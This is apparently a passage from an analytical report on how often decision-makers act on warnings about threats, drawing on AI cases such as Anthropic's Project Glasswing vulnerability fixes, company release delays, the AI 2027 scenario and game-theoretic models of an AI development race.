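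A company can also respond to an evaluation by restricting a model's release instead of pausing development. In April 2026, after the rewrite, Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations instead of the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that no AI developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. A company may therefore have a high *r* for restricting a release and a low *r* for stopping development. An evaluation that could lead to either response needs a separate estimate of *r* for each.

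### How many software flaws defenders fixed

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to help defenders. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic used the model to search open-source software for security flaws and reported them to the maintainers, who are often unpaid. Each report is a warning with an obvious response, which is to fix the flaw. Because Anthropic counts the fixes, the project comes closest to measuring how often people act on warnings about AI threats.

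The published rates vary widely. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since published totals for November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. In the table, "serious" means high or critical severity.

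| Date in 2026 | Group of flaws | Total | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 22 May | All flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | All flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| 2 November | Ledger entries that Anthropic has made public | 7,349 | 217 | 3% |
| 2 November | All findings, including unreported ones | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

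The share of findings fixed in the last row is low mostly because people need time to check the model's findings and write reports. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, considers the row a staggering failure, but maintainers had never heard of most of the 37,966 findings and so could not have responded to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reported the 217 fixes, but the ledger seems to miss many, since Anthropic knew of 629 on the same date. The 12% in the third row is the best starting point for estimating *r*.

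The 12% figure is too low, partly because many of the reports were recent and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thinks its count misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them. But even if all 629 fixes known by November were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, the known fixes would cover only 39% of those flaws after more than five months.

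Some reports also do not call for a response. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. An ideal decision-maker would also reject a false report, so these rejections should not count against *r*. Anthropic's outside reviewers judged about 90% of the findings they had checked by May to be real, but Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) notes that the reviewers probably did not receive a random sample.

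Other factors make the 12% figure too high. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a flaw counts as patched if a fix arrived after the report, whether or not the report prompted the fix. Other researchers use similar AI tools and often find the same flaws. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that duplicate reports had made the project's security mailing list almost unmanageable. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,700 of its own findings as duplicates.

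In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. It could estimate how many flaws would be fixed without its reports by counting how many of these the maintainers fixed before hearing from it. Suppose maintainers fixed 4% of the unreported flaws and 12% of the reported ones over the same period. The formula for caused adoption would then give an *r* of 8/96, or about 8%. The two groups would not be perfectly comparable, because Anthropic tries to report the worst flaws first.

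### Why maintainers did not fix more

By May, maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 (91%) of the 1,596 reports but had fixed only 7% of the flaws they acknowledged. The main obstacle was finding the time and people to write fixes. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

More warnings can lower the response rate even if people are just as willing to respond. The team behind OpenSSL, which many websites use for encryption, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to about 70. Suppose a team like this can handle ten reports a month. It can respond to all nine, but only to ten of the 70, or 14%. The extra reports still have value if the team can pick out the worst ten, but each report is worth much less than it would be to a team with time to spare.

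Picking the worst ten depends on accurate severity ratings, and the model's were poor. Help Net Security reports that 27 of the flaws had entries in the standard public catalogue. The model rated eight of them as critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' review. Of the 27 ratings, 14 were wrong, and 13 of those were too high. A maintainer who followed the model's order would have worked on minor flaws first.

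Maintainers nevertheless fixed serious flaws far more often than others. The May figures imply rates of 14% and 2%, so the covariance between response and gain was positive. If a serious flaw is ten times as important as any other, the gain-weighted response rate was about 12%, twice the unweighted 6%. VulnCheck objects that attackers have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. But a fix is supposed to stop attackers from using a flaw, so this low count can't show that the fixed flaws would have mattered little if left unfixed.

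A fix protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic warns that fixes are often not widely installed until long after their release. The rates in the table therefore measure how maintainers responded, and the share of users whom a report protects could be much lower.

Companies that check their own code seem to do better at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of an Anthropic code-scanning product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a less capable model. Anthropic does not say how many flaws these companies found but left unfixed, so neither figure is a response rate. But the contrast fits the evidence from US cities, which were much more likely to use a tested message if they already sent one. Software companies have staff whose job is to fix their products, and these companies asked for the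 information.

Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion, and says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Many buyers of security tools seem to agree. In a survey of more than 80 US security leaders by Echo, a software security company, 37% said the biggest barrier to better security in the software they depend on was finding more flaws than they could fix. Only 11% said their next investment would be in finding more. If maintainers fix 12% of reported flaws, doubling that rate would produce as many fixes as doubling the number of reports, without adding to the backlog.

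### Government responses

In July 2026 the US government responded to the surge in reports of software flaws with Gold Eagle, a programme to speed up repairs. The Treasury, the Defence Department, the federal cybersecurity agency and private companies are expected to take part. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a response to the growing volume of flaws found by AI. Private groups announced at least five similar projects within about two months. All these projects responded to flaws that models had already found, rather than to forecasts. Gold Eagle created a new channel for handling flaws, but its value will depend on how many more people fix and how much sooner they fix them.

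On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House Accord on AI safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The Accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI had announced the day before that it had shelved GPT-6.1, which was too soon before the signing for that test result to have been the main cause. The summer's incidents and the warnings from company leaders are more plausible causes, but the evidence for them is mostly timing.

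The Accord's effect depends on how many of the companies would otherwise have had no outside auditor, and on whether the companies keep a promise that nobody can enforce.

In the same week, Trump refused to slow AI development (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). He may believe that slowing AI would be worse than any threat he considers plausible. In that case, no realistic forecast would cross his action threshold, and the EVSI of a forecast for this decision is zero. Alternatively, a strong enough warning might make slowing AI the best choice by his own standards, but he would refuse anyway. In that case, the EVSI is positive and *r* is zero.

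On either reading, forecasts are worthless for this decision, but the remedies differ. On the first, evidence that a slowdown would do less harm than he thinks could make forecasts useful again. On the second, making them useful would take political pressure or giving the decision to someone else. Despite the refusal, the forecasts still have some value to the government as a whole, since the same administration set up Gold Eagle.

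### What the Forecasting Research Institute says it changed

None of the changes described so far clearly began with a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the question-ranking exercise in *Conditional Trees*, says its forecasts have influenced important decisions. Its chief executive has published a list of examples, while acknowledging an obvious stake in the matter.

| Claimed effect | What outsiders can check |
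|---|---|
| Informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities | Little, because most of the details are private |
| Advised senior US national security officials | Little, for the same reason |
| Helped to inspire a funder's call for better AI benchmarks | The funder's published description cites the institute's work |
| Informed reports for policymakers and the press | The citations are public, but their effect on decisions is not |

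In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. They expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, but progress on these benchmarks did not explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. Both findings gave a funder a reason to pay for harder and more relevant tests. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, later invited proposals for improved benchmarks. The institute's chief executive says that the tournament partly inspired this, and that the institute was told it had played a role.

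The citation shows that the funder knew about the forecasts, but not what it would have done without them. AI researchers could see without the forecasts that existing benchmarks were becoming too easy for models. If there was a 20% chance that the funder would not otherwise have issued the call, 20% of the call's value should be credited to the forecasts. If they only brought the call forward by a year, the credit should be limited to the value of having it a year earlier.

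The forecasts in this case led to more information, so their value depends on whether a better benchmark changes what a company or government does. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests how that could happen. Once a model scores 100%, the benchmark can't measure how much more capable it is, so OpenAI had to build a new one before reaching its decision. If the forecasts had a 20% chance of causing a better benchmark, and a company would act on its results half the time, only 10% of the possible gain from acting on those results would be due to the forecasts.

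The institute's claims of private influence are harder to assess. It may well have influenced company policies that it can't discuss, and confidentiality is common in this kind of work. One critic replied that AI companies would probably have behaved the same way without the institute's research. Neither side can prove its case with public evidence. A funder could ask the companies and agencies, in confidence, what they had planned before they saw the forecasts and what they did afterwards. Until somebody does this, analysts should not treat these claims as evidence for an especially high *r*.

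The chief executive also acknowledges that the work has so far had much less effect than hoped. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve, so influencing a decision is not always a benefit. A decision-maker who trusts a forecast that is too low may put off a useful defence.

### The reach of *AI 2027*

Some forecasters have aimed at a much larger audience. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. It describes events year by year instead of only giving probabilities. A few weeks after publication, a team member reported that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched an interview about it. By the end of that year, according to a later estimate, more than five million people had read it, videos about it had over 20 million views, and about 80 million people had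 read about it in articles.

These numbers measure how many people received the warning, but not how many believed it, had any authority over AI policy, or acted differently. Readers who already worried about AI were probably more likely to visit, and some of them would have acted without the warning.

Its clearest route to a decision may be through people's careers, because a reader can change jobs without a minister's approval. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that forecasts of AI timelines have had major effects on career decisions. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also draws on such forecasts in its advice. Even a tiny response rate could matter at this scale. If one in 10,000 of the five million readers changed careers because of the scenario, it would have moved 500 people. That would be an *r* of 0.01%, far below any range in the earlier table, but perhaps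 worth more than a single briefing that had a 10% chance of changing one official's mind. (Some of those 500 might join companies that speed up AI development, so the moves would not all reduce the threat.)

A survey experiment can measure part of this effect by showing a forecast of AI timelines to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' views on AI policy. Because the split is random, the comparison isn't biased by worried people seeking out alarming forecasts. But it measures only opinions, and most participants have no policy decision to make. The experiment would provide evidence about *r* only if researchers also recorded actions, such as signing a petition, giving money or applying for a job.

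### How high the response probability is for AI

The changes at AI companies followed tests or incidents, and the best documented effect of a forecast was a decision to fund better tests. One reason for this difference is that a company's own test results concern a product it controls and go straight to people who can delay that product. Outside forecasters have to find someone with the authority to respond and persuade that person that the threat involves them.

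Forecasts may still have contributed to the responses to tests. OpenAI's policy included a Critical level before any of its models reached it, so somebody must have expected that one might. Suppose a company would act on a warning 20% of the time without a written threshold and 50% of the time with one. With the original team's EVSI of 4.6, the threshold raises the value of the test from 0.9 to 2.3. If a forecast persuaded the company to adopt the threshold, the extra 1.4 is part of that forecast's value. An analyst who looked only at what happened just before the response would credit the full 2.3 to the test.

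The public cases are also a selected group, as they were with famine warnings, but probably biased in the opposite direction. Companies announce the models they delay but seldom list the worrying test results they accepted. OpenAI's two delays would mean an *r* of 100% if only two results had warranted a delay, and 20% if ten had. The ranges below are therefore judgements that allow generously for what companies have not disclosed.

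| Decision-maker and response | Evidence | Range for *r* |
|---|---|---|
| AI company adds safeguards or delays a release by weeks after its own tests | Two delays at OpenAI, with no count of results it ignored | 0.2–0.7 |
| AI company stops development for many months | OpenAI's general pauses lasted two weeks or less, and Anthropic weakened its pledge | 0–0.2 |
| Software company fixes flaws in its own code | Large numbers of fixes, with no count of flaws it left alone | 0.4–0.8 |
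| Volunteer maintainers fix flaws that others report | 12% fixed by November, and at most 39% of those reported by May | 0.05–0.35 |
| President Trump slows AI development | Stated refusal | 0–0.05 |
| Any of these acts on an outside forecast alone | No confirmed case; one funding call that a forecast partly inspired | 0–0.2 |

The range for AI companies' own tests is similar to the earlier range of 0.1 to 0.6 for expensive responses whose funding and trigger were agreed beforehand. It starts a little higher because a company can delay its own product without anyone else's agreement. A warning with an EVSI of 4.6 would be worth 0.9 to 3.2 if it came from such a test, and at most 0.9 if it came from an outside forecaster with no arrangement for anyone to respond.

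## Forecasts that persuade and forecasts that mislead

The response-discounted value assumes that an agency either takes the best action after a forecast or keeps its default. Real agencies also buy defences after warnings too weak to justify them, and fail to buy defences that were already worth having before the forecast. When these mistakes are counted, a forecast's value can be higher than its EVSI, or negative.

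### Valuing what an agency really does

The actual decision rule gives the action *d(z)* that the agency really takes after each forecast result *z*. The value of the forecast is the expected loss from the default action *a*₀ minus the expected loss from following that rule:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_s[L(a_0,s)] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathbb{E}_{s|z}[L(d(z),s)]\big]$$

The probabilities and losses are the analyst's best estimates. The agency's own beliefs matter only through what it does. The same value can be split into three parts:

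$$V = \text{EVSI} + D - M$$

As before, *D* is the extra expected loss from a mistaken default. *M* is the extra expected loss from mistakes the agency still makes once it has the forecast. Both are zero for an ideal decision-maker, so the forecast's value equals the EVSI. If the agency in the 10% example ignores three quarters of the original team's warnings, *M* is three quarters of 4.6, and the forecast is worth 1.15, the same value the simple discount gave.

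### A forecast that persuades

Take again the agency that faces a 30% chance of an attack and has not bought the defence. It expects to lose 30 without the defence, which would cost 20, so *D* is 10. Suppose it has not bought because its officials dislike spending money on threats that may not appear, and buy only when the chance of an attack is above 35%.

A forecasting team now offers a forecast that warns of 60% of real threats and gives false warnings in 40% of cases where there is no threat. A warning comes 46% of the time and raises the probability of a real threat to 39%. No warning lowers it to 22%. Both probabilities are above 20%, so an ideal agency would buy either way and the EVSI is zero.

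The real agency buys after a warning, which costs 9.2 on average. After no warning it does nothing, and the attacks that follow, in 12% of all cases, cost another 12. Its expected loss falls from 30 to 21.2, so a forecast with an EVSI of zero is worth 8.8. The agency could save another 1.2, which is *M*, if it also bought after no warning, when the chance of attack is still 22%.

The forecast's entire value of 8.8 comes from correcting the officials' mistake. A one-page memo pointing out that 20 is less than 30 would be worth 10 if it persuaded them, and the forecast would then add nothing. If the forecast came first, the memo would add only 1.2. A funder should therefore buy whichever is cheaper.

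A forecast and a memo can also have value only when used together. Suppose the probability is 10% and the agency buys only above 50%. The original team's warning raises the probability to 47.1%, so the agency still doesn't buy. A memo that persuades the officials to use the right threshold of 20% changes nothing by itself, because 10% is below that too. With both, the agency buys after a warning and gains the full 4.6.

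The analyst has to be sure that the officials are wrong, because the officials may know of costs the analyst has left out, such as staff time or disruption to hospitals. If the defence costs 35, their threshold of 35% is correct and doing nothing at 30% is the right default. The forecast is then worth 1.9, all of it from information, and an analyst who used a cost of 20 would have overstated its value more than fourfold.

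### Separating information from implementation

Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008), in *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, developed a way to separate the two benefits. They compare four situations, which combine current or perfect information with current or perfect practice by doctors. One of their examples is orlistat, an obesity drug that about half of eligible UK patients were receiving. The table gives the expected benefit per patient in pounds, with a year of life in full health valued at £30,000.

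| | Current information | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 82 | 82 |
| Every patient gets the best-value treatment | 163 | 187 |

The EVPI is the difference along the bottom row, £24 per patient or £2.0 million for the eligible population. The value of perfect implementation is the difference down the first column, £81 per patient or £6.8 million. Orlistat was already good value on the existing evidence, so persuading doctors to prescribe it was worth more than three times as much as resolving the remaining uncertainty.

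The two figures in the top row are equal because Fenwick and colleagues first assume that research alone does not change what doctors do, which makes research without persuasion worth nothing. They then relax that assumption. They estimate that if publishing research raised the share of patients on orlistat from 50% to 60%, whatever the research found, the gain would be about £1.3 million. If the share fell to 40%, the loss would be about £1.4 million. They suggest that this could happen when doctors misunderstand the research, or when they respond to evidence that a treatment works and ignore its cost.

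In their other cases, the relative value of research and implementation varied widely. For zanamivir, a flu drug that almost no eligible patients were receiving, research was worth up to £5.6 million and implementation up to £6.6 million. Dentists were removing healthy wisdom teeth in 80% of the cases studied, although the evidence was clear that they should not, so more research was worth nothing and changing their practice was worth up to £5.7 million. In a later application to advanced prostate cancer, *Value of information and value of implementation* (Hoomans, Fenwick and colleagues, 2008) valued perfect information at more than £13 million and perfect implementation at more than £4 million.

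If a funder judged research on wisdom teeth by how many dentists changed their practice, it would credit a new trial with a benefit that could have been achieved without one. Fenwick and colleagues object to methods of valuing research that make this mistake. They agree that research influences practice, but say that this is not the main reason to do research, and that research is not necessarily a cost-effective way to change what doctors do.

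Unlike in their basic case, good enough information would change the behaviour of the agency facing a 30% threat without any separate persuasion. If a clairvoyant told the officials that an attack was certain, they would buy, since 100% is above their 35% threshold. Perfect information would reduce the agency's expected loss from 30 to 6, so it is worth 24, of which 14 is the EVPI and 10 comes from correcting the agency's default.

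### When stronger evidence gets a stronger response

Uptake, the number of people who change their behaviour, may also depend on how convincing the results are. Grimm et al. point out in *Assessing the expected value of research* that the methods used in practice ignore a study's effect on uptake. Their own model includes that effect, but according to Heath (2021) in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation*, it assumes the effect is the same however strong the evidence is. Heath's method lets uptake depend on the result.

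Heath's example is a new treatment that lowers the risk of a serious medical event but can have side effects. On current evidence it is worth $5,600 more per patient than standard care, but there is only a 57% chance that it is the better value, and doctors do not use it. She assumes that nobody will adopt it until that chance reaches 60%, and that use then rises in a straight line, reaching every patient at 100%. She simulates thousands of possible study results, works out the new probability and resulting uptake for each, and averages the benefits.

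| Proposed study | Value per patient, allowing for uptake |
|---|---|
| Side effects in 60 patients | $6,086 |
| Quality of life in 100 people who have had the event | $1,924 |
| Trial with 200 patients on each treatment | $1,778 |

The largest study is worth the least. The new treatment was already the better choice on average, so these values include the benefit of moving doctors off a mistaken default. Persuading every doctor to use it based on existing evidence would be worth $5,600 per patient, about three times as much as either of the last two studies and nearly as much as the first. Heath does not give an EVSI without the adjustment, so it is unclear how much of each figure comes from the information itself.

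The same idea can change which forecasting team an agency should hire. In the 10% example, the original team's forecasts have an EVSI of 4.6, and the cautious team, which seldom gives a false warning, has an EVSI of 3.8. Suppose the chance that officials buy rises linearly from 0% when the probability of an attack is 20% to 100% when an attack is certain. They then act on 34% of the original team's warnings, which put the probability at 47.1%, and on 81% of the cautious team's, which put it at 84.7%. This makes the original team's forecasts worth 1.6 and the cautious team's worth 3.1.

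This advantage depends entirely on the assumed line. The officials whom Vivalt and Coville tested paid too little attention to how precise results were, and if officials respond to both teams alike, the original team is better again. Heath acknowledges that the true relationship is hard to determine and suggests testing several. Her faster method makes this practical, since it took between one sixth and one sixtieth of the slower method's computing time and its answers differed by no more than about 6%.

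### A forecast that misleads

A forecast can also do harm when an agency acts on it regardless of its quality. In the 10% example, an ideal agency ignores the weaker team's warnings. An agency that buys after every one of them raises its expected loss from 10 to 11.4, so the forecast is worth −1.4 even if it is free.

In this case, acting on more warnings increases the agency's loss, from about 0.35 if it acts on a quarter of them to 1.4 if it acts on all of them. Anyone trying to make officials more responsive to warnings should first check whether the warnings are worth acting on.

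An agency often can't tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose it hires a team that is equally likely to be the original team or the weaker one, and buys after every warning. On average the forecast is worth half of 4.6 minus half of 1.4, or 1.6. Acting on the warnings is right as long as the chance of having the original team is above about 23%. Below that, the agency should ignore every warning. If a track record showed which team it had, the agency would act only on the original team's warnings and gain 2.3 on average, so at even odds the track record is worth 0.7.

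A very accurate forecast can mislead too. Suppose the attack would cause a loss of only 15, less than the price of the defence, so the agency should never buy the defence. If a warning from the original team frightens the agency into buying, its expected loss rises from 1.5 to 3.7. The officials have judged the threat correctly but chosen the wrong response, like the doctors who see that a treatment works and overlook its cost.

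An agency that expects to make such mistakes may be right to refuse a forecast. In 1967 I. J. Good argued that people who maximise expected utility should always accept free and relevant information. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good assumed people are certain they will revise their beliefs correctly. Without that certainty, it can be irrational to accept the information. The weaker team's forecast, for example, has a value of zero for officials who read it correctly and −1.4 for officials who overreact, so an agency that sees any chance of overreacting should decline it.

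### When other people react

An agency that makes no mistakes can still lose from a forecast that other people also see. Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) shows this with a market in which people trade claims to next year's corn. The harvest will be good or bad, and nobody can plant more or store any. A trader who alone learns the outcome in advance can make a large profit. If everybody learns it, prices change but the amount of corn does not, so the community should pay nothing for a public forecast.

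Preventing a forecast might even make people better off. If the news reveals which claims will be worthless before people have traded, the owners of those claims can no longer sell them. Risk-averse traders who do not know in advance which claims will be worthless would rather trade first. Insurance has the same problem. Suppose an AI-enabled attack will cost one of two equally likely targets 100, and the two companies plan to sign an agreement to pay 50 each. If a forecaster names the target before they sign, the other company has no reason to sign, and the target loses the full 100. The average loss is still 50 each, but a risk-averse company would have preferred not to know.

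Hirshleifer found that public information does have social value when people can use it to change what they produce. In the insurance example, suppose each company can buy a defence for 20. Without a forecast, both would buy one, spending 40 in total. With a forecast, only the target buys one, so the total falls to 20. The case for public threat forecasts is therefore strong when somebody can build a defence in response, and weak when the forecasts only shift losses between people.

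Hirshleifer also warned that private demand is a poor guide to social value. He imagined a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces knowledge worth $5 about which horse is fastest. Several owners, each sure of winning bets on their own horse, might pay for it together. Investors might likewise pay a lot for early news of an AI model that will hurt a rival company's share price, though their profit would come mostly from the people they traded with.

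Attackers react as well. Suppose a public evaluation shows that AI systems can break into hospitals but not into the power grid, and that a successful attack causes a loss of 100. An attacker who would have chosen between the two at random now chooses the hospitals, which raises the expected loss from 50 to 100 if the hospitals have no defence. If they can buy a defence for 20 that is ready in time with probability *q*, the expected loss is 20 + 100(1 − *q*), so publication helps only if *q* is above 70%. If *q* is 50%, publication raises the expected loss to 70, while a private warning to the hospitals would keep the attacker choosing at random and reduce it to 45.

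### Whether forecasts speed up the AI race

A more serious worry about AI forecasts is that they will make competitors hurry. If a company or government believes that very powerful AI is close and that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage, it may cut safety work to get ahead. *AI 2027* reached millions of readers with a forecast of this kind. If such forecasts speed up development, the harm could outweigh all the good defenders do with them.

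Economic models support part of the argument. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken developers' incentives to be safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model, in which safety slows a developer down and developers may or may not know each other's capabilities.

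A simple version shows why knowing more can hurt. Two firms have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability plus the safety it gives up. The firm with the higher score wins, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety. A firm gains only if it wins and there is no disaster.

If neither firm knows either firm's capability, each balances the chance of winning against the risk of disaster and chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both capabilities, the trailing firm cuts its safety level to 0, since it has nothing to lose. The leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead, so its safety level equals the gap between their capabilities. That gap averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67% on average.

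This is information about who is ahead, which resembles a published capability evaluation more than a forecast of danger. The result also depends on the firms choosing only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because firms that can hide progress until they release a product can build a longer lead before their rivals respond. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly concludes that firms push the technology further when information about rivals arrives more slowly, though they still advance to a risky threshold when they can see everything.

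Beliefs about danger work in the opposite direction from beliefs about the prize. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and restrain themselves when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each expects the other to do. One condition in their model is

$$\lambda^{\text{eff}} \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here λ is, roughly, the yearly chance of disaster from racing, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of top development speed, and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. When the condition holds, both firms do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing forever. If safety advances at half of top speed and profits grow by 4% a year, the threshold is 2%. A credible forecast that raised the firms' estimate of λ from 1% to 5% would move it past the threshold. Either firm might still gain by moving ahead alone,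 so the forecast would not guarantee restraint.

The effect of a forecast therefore depends on what it predicts. A forecast that powerful AI is near and hugely profitable makes winning the race look more valuable, while a forecast that it is dangerous makes racing look riskier. Many forecasts of imminent AI do both. Certainty may also encourage racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rivalry between countries, suggests that knowing exactly what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident frontrunner to race, whereas uncertainty leaves neither side sure of victory.

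Nobody seems to have measured whether a published forecast made any company or government move faster. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could take unsafe actions that earned more and moved them ahead faster, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The finding in the title fits the idea that people will be less careful if a forecast convinces them they are losing. But the experiment tested the effect of falling behind, not of reading a forecast, and the setback hurt only the participant who took the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that companies respond to rivals' announcements by rushing out their own releases and cutting short safety evaluations, which is plausible but is not a measurement.

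There are also reasons to doubt a large effect. AI companies know their own progress better than outside forecasters, and they already had strong commercial reasons to hurry. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies, who expect very powerful AI, spoke in favour of slowing down, and Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter supporting work on how to do it. This is only modest evidence, because supporting a slowdown is easier than slowing down. Governments may be easier to influence than companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that fear of lagging behind a rival could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

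If forecasts do speed up competition, safety research suffers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for this research at each level of capability and draws people and AI systems away from it.

This risk matters more for outside forecasts because defenders are less likely to act on them. Suppose the original team's forecast is worth 0.9 because it has a 20% chance of moving defenders, but it might also start a race that raises the probability of the attack from 10% to 15%. The forecast does more harm than good if the chance of starting the race is above about 21%. If the chance of moving defenders is only 5%, that threshold falls to about 5%. A company that wants to race needs little persuading, while a defender may need money, authority and other people's agreement, so a forecast could easily be more likely to start a race than to move defenders.

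### Whether valuing persuasion rewards exaggeration

One objection to counting persuasion as part of a forecast's value is that it can reward dishonesty. In the 30% example, the honest forecast was worth 8.8. If the team instead issued a warning whatever it found, and the officials believed it, they would always buy. Their expected loss would be 20, and the forecast would be worth 10. A funder who paid for results would therefore pay the team 1.2 more for the dishonest forecast.

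This is a problem for anyone who rewards forecasters using the actual decision rule, but the formula does not favour exaggeration in general. It uses the analyst's honest probabilities, so a lie scores well only when it corrects a mistake. If the same team always warned about the 10% threat, the agency would always buy and lose 20 instead of 10. The lie would be worth −10, compared with 4.6 for the team's honest forecasts.

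Exaggeration can also lead officials to ignore later forecasts. If discovering the lie would make them ignore the team's next forecast, which would have been worth 4.6, a 26% chance of discovery is enough to cancel the gain of 1.2. If they would ignore the next ten such forecasts, a 2.6% chance is enough.

The better reply is that the funder can account for the two benefits separately, as Fenwick and colleagues do. It can pay forecasters for accuracy, using a proper score, and pay someone else to explain to officials why 20 is less than 30. If the explanation works, it is worth 10, the same as the lie. The funder should still consider persuasion when deciding which honest forecasts to pay for and how to present them.

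That reply is less comforting when officials have heard the explanation and rejected it. A forecaster who thinks the officials are making a terrible mistake may be tempted to exaggerate. But the forecaster is then relying on a private judgement that the officials' threshold is wrong, and the lie takes away their chance to show that it is right. If the defence really costs them 35, always buying it leaves them 5 worse off than doing nothing.

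## Benefits that come later or reach other users

The calculations so far count only what one agency does soon after it receives a forecast. Defenders of forecasting say an ignored forecast can still do good. Officials may return to it in a crisis, people outside the agency may use it, and it may show which forecasters deserve trust. Some people also value a forecast because it helps them understand the world. An analyst can and should include each of these benefits in the calculation, because no evidence could disprove a general statement that somebody may use a forecast one day.

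### A decision that comes up again

Officials who ignored a warning may look at it again after an attack or a change of government. The value of the forecast is then a sum over the future dates on which they might decide:

$$V = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \delta^t\,\pi_t\,r_t\,E_t$$

Here π*ₜ* is the chance that the decision is open in year *t*, *rₜ* is the response probability if it is open, and *Eₜ* is the forecast's remaining EVSI in that year. The discount factor δ makes later benefits count for less, and *T* is the last year that matters.

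*Eₜ* falls as the forecast goes stale. Suppose the agency's defence lasts a year, so it can decide again every year, and let σ be the chance that the original team's forecast still describes the threat. If it does not, the probability of an attack is back to 10%. An old warning then raises the probability from 10% to (10 + 37.1σ)%, and the forecast is worth

$$E = 0.17\,\big(100(0.10 + 0.371\sigma) - 20\big) = 6.3\sigma - 1.7$$

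or zero if that is negative. A fresh forecast is worth the usual 4.6. When σ is one half, the forecast is worth 1.45, less than a third as much. Below 27% it is worth nothing, because the old warning no longer takes the agency past its 20% threshold.

Suppose officials ignore the forecast this year, but in each later year there is a 20% chance that something reopens the question. When that happens, if the old warning still justifies buying, they act on it half the time. Future benefits lose 5% of their value each year. The table shows how much the result depends on the forecast's half-life, the time σ takes to fall by half.

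| Half-life of the forecast | How long a warning can still change the decision | Value of the ignored forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Never goes stale | Forever | 8.7 |
| 4 years | 7.6 years | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 3.8 years | 0.4 |
| 1 year | 1.9 years | 0.1 |
| 6 months | 11 months | 0 |

Leaving out staleness makes the ignored forecast look worth almost twice as much as one the agency uses immediately and only once. With a half-life of a year, later use adds almost nothing, and the forecast is worth far less than the team's price of 3.

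Nobody seems to have measured how quickly AI threat forecasts go out of date, but some of the facts behind them change within months. In late 2024 the AI Digest opened a survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. The organisers also told forecasters that the annualised revenue of three AI companies was $4.7 billion, a figure that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August. By December the true figure was about $6.4 billion.

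Forecasts about slower matters, such as how long a hospital takes to recover from an attack, should last longer.

Health economists have a similar problem when they decide how many years of patients will benefit from a trial. They often use 10 to 20 years without a clear reason. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, argue that this horizon stands in for changes in technology, prices and evidence, and that analysts should model those changes directly. In their simplified example, the value of information for the whole decision could rise or fall over time, but the value of information about the things current research could measure tended to decline.

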